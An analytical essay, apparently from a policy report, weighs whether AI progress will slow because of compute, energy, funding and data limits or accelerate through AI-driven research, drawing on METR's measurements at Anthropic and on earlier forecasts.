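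The size of a slowdown depends heavily on whether progress in methods itself depends on compute. If methods keep improving 3-fold a year regardless, a fall in compute growth from 4-fold to 1.3-fold a year reduces the growth of effective compute from 12-fold to 3.9-fold. A tenfold gain then takes 1.7 years instead of 0.9, so the pace roughly halves. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that progress in methods depends on compute for experiments, which makes the growth of the time horizon proportional to the growth of compute on a logarithmic scale. On that assumption, the same fall cuts the pace by about four-fifths, and the time horizon doubles about every three years instead of every seven months.

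Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With this slowdown, they projected that AI would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Their model assumes that AI systems will not take over the research and improve methods without more compute.

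Evidence from 2025 favours the milder version. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. Whitfill and colleagues' model could still be right, because it also counts compute used for experiments, and OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled that year.

### Electricity and chips

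OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. If OpenAI kept tripling its capacity every year, it would need about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and 460 by the end of 2030, enough to power far more homes than the United States has. This growth therefore has to slow before 2030. OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 already implies a slight slowdown, to about 2.5-fold a year if the figure is 12.

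Construction times lengthen before electricity becomes scarce in absolute terms. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long a developer waits for each new scale of investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
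| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 |
| Have an advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. The delays accumulate because investors want to see what one increase earns before they pay for the next. A trillion-dollar cluster of chips would therefore arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend suggests.

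So far this slowdown has hardly shown up. The calculation assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute, valued in dollars, was growing 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in compute spending at 3-fold for OpenAI and 4-fold for Anthropic. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Builders can also beat the usual lead times, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though Epoch AI still gives about two years for a one-gigawatt site. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power while tripling its electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt.

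The limit from chip supply is easier to date. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute could grow faster than chip production if they took a larger share. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Their growth therefore has to slow towards that of the chip industry somewhere around 2028 to 2030.

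There were signs of a compute shortage in 2026. By May, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI estimated that demand for running models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them. This undermines the assumption that hardware alone guarantees 1.3-fold growth, because when rental prices rise, developers who rent chips get less compute per dollar, however good the chips are. But software can stretch the supply. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

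### Money

If training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today will give way in four years to one that costs $150 billion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, argued that this growth could continue until 2030 if revenue kept tripling each year. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone, from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion.

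Growing 4-fold a year would become harder once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. The whole industry would then have to more than double its investment each year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically, which would require it to be about as useful as optimists expect.

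### Training data

Developers can't increase the supply of human writing the way they can buy more chips. The amount of data used to train frontier models grew 2.6-fold a year from 2010, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Two models released in 2025, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, used 36 and 40 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, a training dataset would reach about 250 trillion tokens in two more years. That is slightly more than the estimated 240 trillion in Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, before low-quality text is filtered out.

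*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, reaches a similar result from a different argument. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and they need more training text than dense models for the same compute. A very sparse model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Developers can fill part of the gap by reusing text. Training on the same text about five times is nearly as good as using five times as much new text, and repetition still helps somewhat up to about fifteen passes.

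Repeating training data too many times makes models worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, and their error on new text eventually rose because they were memorising the material. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty for having too little text grows with the size of the model. The Chinchilla formula misses this because it treats the error from model size and the error from data as independent and simply adds them.

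Yet the same experiments show how much developers can still gain from a fixed supply of text. One model trained on 100 million tokens had a loss of 3.88 with an ordinary setting for weight decay, a technique that discourages memorisation by keeping parameters small. A much stronger setting reduced the loss to 3.42. Hiding random words in the input during training helped further, about as much as having 1.3 times the text. These models are tiny, though, and were trained on several hundred thousand times less text than Llama 4 Scout.

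The other remedy, synthetic data (text written by AI systems), has had mixed results. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reviews a study of over a thousand models in which the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased web text, while rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. In another study, models trained on synthetic mathematics stopped improving after about 300 billion tokens. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives a more favorable view of synthetic text that stays close to human originals and is tailored to what the model has yet to learn.

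Training on text is already close to the data limit, which probably makes progress more expensive rather than stopping it. The limit helps explain why developers have turned to reinforcement learning, which needs problems to solve instead of more text.

### Reinforcement learning loses its head start

Reinforcement learning gave developers several years' worth of progress for little extra compute because they started with so little of it. Ord calculates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that if this stage uses 1% as much compute as the earlier training on text, increasing it tenfold raises total compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for that earlier training. Once the two stages use equal amounts, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, a 5.5-fold increase.

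xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached this point. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote that November that other companies were probably not far off. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had forecast the same crossing for about 2026, after which this type of training could grow only as fast as total compute.

Ord adds that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning model, o1, a 100-fold increase in the compute used for answering raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord estimates that OpenAI would need a millionfold increase to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. The remaining option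 is to use more compute to answer, which the developer or customer pays for with every question.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this but doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord estimated it from a few points on charts whose numbers OpenAI had removed, and better training methods can steepen the curve. In one comparison, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase as a standard one. The number of tokens needed to reach a given score also falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December.

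Whether reinforcement learning has a ceiling of its own is unclear. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits its results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after training with compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. Ceilings differed between training methods, so a developer held back by one method's ceiling can switch to another method. Most of the usual refinements changed the steepness but had little effect on the ceiling.

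A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the levelling-off usually appears only in a late stage that most training runs never reach. Before then, a formula with no ceiling, in which multiplying compute by a given factor always brings the same gain, fits about as well as one with a ceiling. Both formulas reliably predicted mathematics results at up to twice the compute they were fitted on, but they were less reliable for coding and planning. Developers plan tenfold increases, which are well beyond that range.

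Capabilities kept rising through the period in which reinforcement learning was expected to lose its early advantage. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 15 points a year, slightly above the average since reasoning models appeared. Ord had allowed for "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5, so progress through 2026 doesn't contradict his argument, but another two years at this rate would be hard to reconcile with it.

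### Work that a computer can't mark

Developers need a substitute for automatic checking to extend reinforcement learning from mathematics and code to essays or research plans, and the model will learn whatever that substitute rewards. This limit already affects some tasks more than others, which is consistent with METR's finding that models are much better at software than at designing useful tests.

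*Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the most direct experiment here, trained small models with different combinations of tasks and rewards. When the reward came from checking answers, performance on open-ended tasks soon levelled off, whatever tasks the models had practised on. When it came from a reward model, a second AI system trained to predict which answers people prefer, performance kept improving as the practice tasks became more open-ended. So skill in mathematics doesn't simply carry over to everything else, and developers have to reward open-ended work directly. The experiment covered only single answers, and long projects may be harder.

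Many developers now use rubrics, which break quality down into separate criteria for an AI judge to score. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubrics with checkable answers worked better than using either alone. The weak point of rubrics is the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but warns that training with rubrics depends strongly on the judge's quality. A judge's random mistakes may average out, but a consistent preference for confident or flattering answers would not.

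### Do present methods lack something essential?

The limits so far are all on inputs. Some researchers think that present methods can improve AI only up to a point, however much developers put in. Hobbs and colleagues report the view that AI systems work mainly by sophisticated memorisation and filling in between examples they have seen, and that their enormous knowledge hides weak reasoning.

The strongest argument for a plateau is that language models are poor at continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills while in use. A new employee makes mistakes, gets corrected a few times and is much better at the job after six months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can take notes and reread them, but notes about a skill are a poor substitute for having it. Developers compensate by training on huge numbers of examples, which works for programming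 because examples and automatic checks are plentiful. Much of the remaining work is specific to one firm or one patient, so there are too few examples to train on. On this view, AI's usefulness could level off even if the scaling laws continued to hold, because those laws describe loss, which measures how well a model predicts the kind of text developers already have.

The memorisation part of this argument has become less convincing. Hobbs and colleagues already called it disputed, citing evidence that advanced models carry out key elements of reasoning. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Memorisation is a poor explanation for such contributions, because mathematicians publish new theorems that a system could not have looked up.

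The lack of continual learning is a more serious gap, but it limits some kinds of work much more than others, and developers partly make up for it by releasing a retrained model every few months. In the OECD's own "progress continues" scenario, AI completes month-long professional tasks in 2030 even though the gap remains. The gap is therefore a good reason to expect AI to disappoint in jobs that depend on local experience, but only weak evidence that capability in general will stop growing soon. If researchers find a way to close it, progress would probably jump.

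### Slowdown, pause or plateau

Limits on chips, power and data would mostly slow progress. Even if budgets stopped growing, developers would still buy better chips every year and keep using their older ones. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, even if the growth of frontier compute slows by then.

In a pause, by contrast, an old method is running out and its replacement hasn't arrived. Reasoning models show how a new method can end or prevent a pause. Since they appeared in September 2024, the best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Epoch found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Without reasoning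 models, the past two years would have looked like a marked slowdown. But the timing of new methods is unpredictable, and for lawmakers a ten-year pause would be the same as a plateau.

Progress would truly plateau only if compute stopped growing or stopped helping, methods stopped improving, and nobody found a replacement for years. The same investors pay for the chips, the experiments, the training problems and the researchers, so a collapse in funding could cause all of these failures together. I expect that a plateau is more likely to come from such a collapse than from a shortage of electricity or text. *AI in 2030* also lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, alongside tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

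In its first year, a plateau would be hard to distinguish from a temporary pause, because test scores would be flat in both cases. Spending would be a better indicator. Continued chip orders and hiring of researchers would mean that developers were still searching for a new method at full effort. A quick recovery would be much less likely if they were cancelling data centres and shrinking their research teams.

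## Why progress could speed up: AI that does AI research

Forecasts of a slowdown, such as the one by Whitfill and colleagues, often assume that people will go on doing AI research. If AI takes over much of that work instead, methods could improve faster even while growth in chips and text slows down. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. It works as a loop:

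1. A developer's researchers use the latest model to write code, run experiments and choose what to try next.
2. With its help, they find better training methods sooner.
3. Better methods give the developer a more capable model for the same training compute.
4. The researchers switch to the new model, and the loop starts again.

Feedback of this kind is common in technology and doesn't guarantee acceleration. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that this isn't certain. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow if each improvement were harder to find than the last. They ask what conditions would produce self-sustaining acceleration,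 in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips.

### When the loop feeds itself

The economist Charles Jones published a widely used model of research in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. In simplified form:

g = R^λ / A^β

- A is the efficiency of AI methods. When A doubles, developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability.
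- g is the growth rate of A.
- R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI systems that do research, and compute for experiments.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the pace. If it is lower, the gain is smaller, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

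If effort stays constant, g falls as A rises. To keep g constant, developers have to multiply their effort by 2^(β/λ) every time A doubles. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate of 0.32 for productivity in the US economy, so keeping the same pace takes nearly nine times as much research effort each time productivity doubles. Cunningham and colleagues put the return for AI at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of methods have both grown about threefold a year. At that return, effort only has to double each time efficiency doubles.

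Now suppose that AI does some of the research, so that better methods add to research effort by producing better models. A simple way to write this is R = A^s, with the number of people and chips held fixed. The exponent s measures how strongly better methods feed back into research. If s is 0.5, a fourfold gain in efficiency doubles research effort. Substituting A^s for R gives:

g = A^(λs) / A^β = A^(λs − β)

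The growth rate rises with A if λs is greater than β, which is the same as:

(λ/β) × s > 1

The left-hand side is the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, progress accelerates without outside help; if it is exactly 1, the pace stays constant; and if it is below 1, progress slows. The table shows one case above 1 and one below, both with λ and β set to 1 and a first doubling of efficiency that takes 12 months.

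| Doubling of efficiency | Loop that fades (s = 0.5) | Loop that takes off (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 3 months |
| All five | about 11 years | under 3 years |

To hold the pace of progress, developers would need to double their research effort each time efficiency doubles. In the fading case, effort rises only 1.41-fold with each doubling of efficiency, so the next doubling takes longer. In the take-off case, it rises 2.8-fold, so the next doubling comes sooner. The doubling times then add up to a finite total of 41 months, as they do to a finite total under the OECD's accelerating rule, and some limit would stop the process before then.

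Real developers also hire people and buy chips every year, so even a weak loop speeds up progress. If the loop supplies half of the growth in research effort that steady progress requires (a strength of 0.5), hiring and chips have to supply only the other half, and the same growth in staff and chips supports twice the pace. In general, methods end up improving 1/(1 − strength) times as fast as they would without feedback, and then hold that pace. A developer whose pace of progress has doubled may therefore have a loop well short of the threshold, and may see no further acceleration.

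### How strong the loop is now

To gauge the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling efficiency should raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points, as much as doubling training compute would. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research effort, or roughly 15% more effort per point. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

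The best available figure is about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overrate such gains and labour is only one part of research. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

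This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency triples each year. If methods improve tenfold a year instead, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, below the observed 9%. The threshold could also be higher than 15%, because research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding tools internally had grown 100-fold in six months. These inputs are too uncertain for the estimate to show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

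### What could weaken the loop

The strength of the loop can also change as AI takes over more of the work. The most obvious bottleneck is compute for experiments. OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024, and most of the rest went on experiments. If a researcher needs a week to devise and program an experiment and another week of computer time to run it, an AI that did the first part instantly would only cut the cycle from two weeks to one. AI could perhaps ease this bottleneck by designing smaller or better-chosen experiments. Economists have tried to measure how far extra labour can replace extra compute in AI research, but their results are inconclusive.

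AI may also help with only some parts of model training. Cunningham and colleagues show how this produces a "growth spurt" that ends by itself. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. The overall gain never reaches a factor of two, however good AI becomes at the second stage. Other improvements have a natural ceiling. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

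Bursts of progress are most likely where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster. A new architecture is harder to check, because its advantage may appear only in a large, expensive training run. If many methods work well only at large scale, AI could discover excellent ones that developers can't yet afford to use. However, researchers may have found so many methods of this kind because they expected more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at smaller scale.

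Human judgment could be another bottleneck if AI writes code quickly but chooses poor research questions. Recent evidence suggests that AI's judgment is improving. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's. Its 2025 models made the better decision 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Money can relieve some of these shortages. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better models possible. This loop is slower, because data centres and chip factories take years to build, but it needs a smaller return to research. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI can replace workers in most tasks, so investment buys additional workers as well as machines. Even with their low return to research of 0.32, growth accelerates if 1% more of this capital raises output by more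 than 0.68%. Replacing workers in most tasks is a demanding condition, and they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Why METR's trials of programmers stopped working

The loop can speed up only if AI makes researchers faster, and METR first looked for this effect among programmers. Between February and June 2025, it asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Tasks on which AI was allowed took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The study was careful, but it tested early-2025 tools and is now mainly of historical interest.

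METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it published the results and explained why it didn't trust them.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
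| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR could not fairly compare work done with and without AI because developers had become too reluctant to work without it. A growing number refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

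The trial therefore lost the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so the true speed-up was probably larger than measured. Time was also hard to measure because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while they waited. METR has considered giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding work back. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but that would make recruitment even harder.

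Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Using a standard economic formula, METR calculated that the same increase would multiply the total output of researchers who had previously spent half their time coding by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Every formula METR tried gave a figure above 2. These results assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the real gain is much smaller.

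### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then studied the pace of progress across a whole company, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

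The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

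Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Recent unreleased models also raised an Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Outsiders can't test the internal models that are evidence against this view.

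METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, although it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

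The public can check the estimated pace much better than the explanation for it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are close to the figures Cunningham and colleagues lack. Without this information, nobody outside can calculate how strong Anthropic's feedback loop is.

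Midway through the study, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Readers have to take METR's guess of 80% on trust, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

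If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra took no part in METR's study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on training compute and methods. If the growth of compute hasn't changed, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes. Better methods require researchers' work and experiments. If these count equally and the growth of compute for experiments hasn't sped up, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, so Cotra suggests that researchers may now be working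 about ten times as fast.

This estimate agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly 12-fold speed-up. But such reports have been unreliable before, and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If researchers' work counted for a third instead of half, the same reasoning would give a speed-up of 8 to 27 times. METR's estimate of 2.8 times, based on code output, is far lower, partly because it covers only coding and earlier models. If the true speed-up were close to 2.8 times, either AI has caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks, or researchers' work counts for more.

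Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the strength of the loop. A strength of 0.5 could explain the doubling without any further acceleration, while a strength above 1 would make the doubling an early stage of much faster progress. One year of test scores fits both explanations. The lack of obvious bottlenecks favours the second, but Anthropic redacted the details of that finding as well.

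### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, meeting it requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause.

Anthropic's assessment of its own progress changed within a few months. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*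 (November 2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR had found bigger problems with Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It wrote in a review that May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and overly crude questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it, which is what METR found at Anthropic later that year.

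In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, it amended the prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both of these later statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

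The announcement is therefore mainly a forecast, and it adds little to METR's evidence about the current pace. The forecast deserves some weight because Anthropic knows more than anyone else about its next models. But the company was also about to sell shares, and reports of rapid progress attract investors, though they also invite tighter regulation. The dispute over 1.97 and 2 is not very important, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show when the company passed a factor of two.

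### Faster at what?

METR's figures come from benchmarks of tasks with a clear goal and usually an answer that a computer can check. They are good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster at such tasks, but this is becoming difficult to track because the models are reaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks.

It is still uncertain how much faster AI is improving at other work. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggest it may do so soon.

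In theory, the loop could accelerate without reaching most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help AI research from the broad ones that make AI useful elsewhere, and only the narrow ones feed the loop. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at software, mathematics and similar tasks while making slow progress at work that is hard to check or that depends on data nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to come before a broad one.

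Narrow progress could also suddenly become broad. For example, an AI that is good only at optimising training methods might solve continual learning. Trends in current test scores would give little warning of such a discovery.

Until then, the case for planning around a doubled pace is strongest where a computer can easily check the result. This applies to a regulator worried about automated hacking, because an attack either works or fails. A ministry planning for AI in teaching or social work has much less reason to expect the same speed.

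## How earlier predictions of plateau and breakthrough turned out

People have predicted plateaus and breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. The best-known recent prediction of a plateau dates from the end of 2024.

### The "wall" of 2024

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that gains from pre-training, the first stage of training, had levelled off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "there is no wall".

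The reports were about one stage of training, pre-training, but many readers concluded that AI itself was about to stop improving. The reports' claims about pre-training have held up fairly well. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming, and it was so expensive to run that OpenAI soon stopped offering it to software developers. The best guess in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), given with very wide uncertainty, is that no leading company trained a substantially larger model in the following year.

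The broader conclusion proved wrong within weeks. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a forecasting survey prompted by the debate over whether AI progress had hit a wall. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, midway through. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores for five benchmarks, four of which appear below.

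| Benchmark | Before o3 | With o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |

GPT-5's release in August 2025 revived talk of a plateau. Its scores were far above those of GPT-4, but many users noticed little difference. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in stages, through o1 and o3, so people who followed the field compared GPT-5 with o3 and saw a small step. Most other people had never tried a reasoning model. Altman said that fewer than 1% of free users had been using one on a given day. GPT-5 was supposed to fix this by turning on reasoning automatically when needed, but the software that did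 this broke down on launch day, which made the model seem worse than it was. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, whose friendly tone many people missed.

User reactions will also remain an incomplete measure of progress, because people who ask for recipes and polite emails were already getting good answers in 2024 and can't see improvement in mathematics or programming. Their reactions are decent evidence of how useful a new model is for everyday requests, but weak evidence of the capabilities that worry someone regulating hacking tools.

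### Mathematics as a test of forecasts

Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that in September 2026 OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents that settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The question was one of the six remaining Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI released 706 more results in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians confirmed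 it the next day with several checking programs.

Few forecasters had expected this so soon. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that regularly asks the same experts about AI. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of them gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035 as of June 2026. But that question had only 17 forecasters and a stricter condition, since the AI has to work independently and the proof has to appear in a journal.

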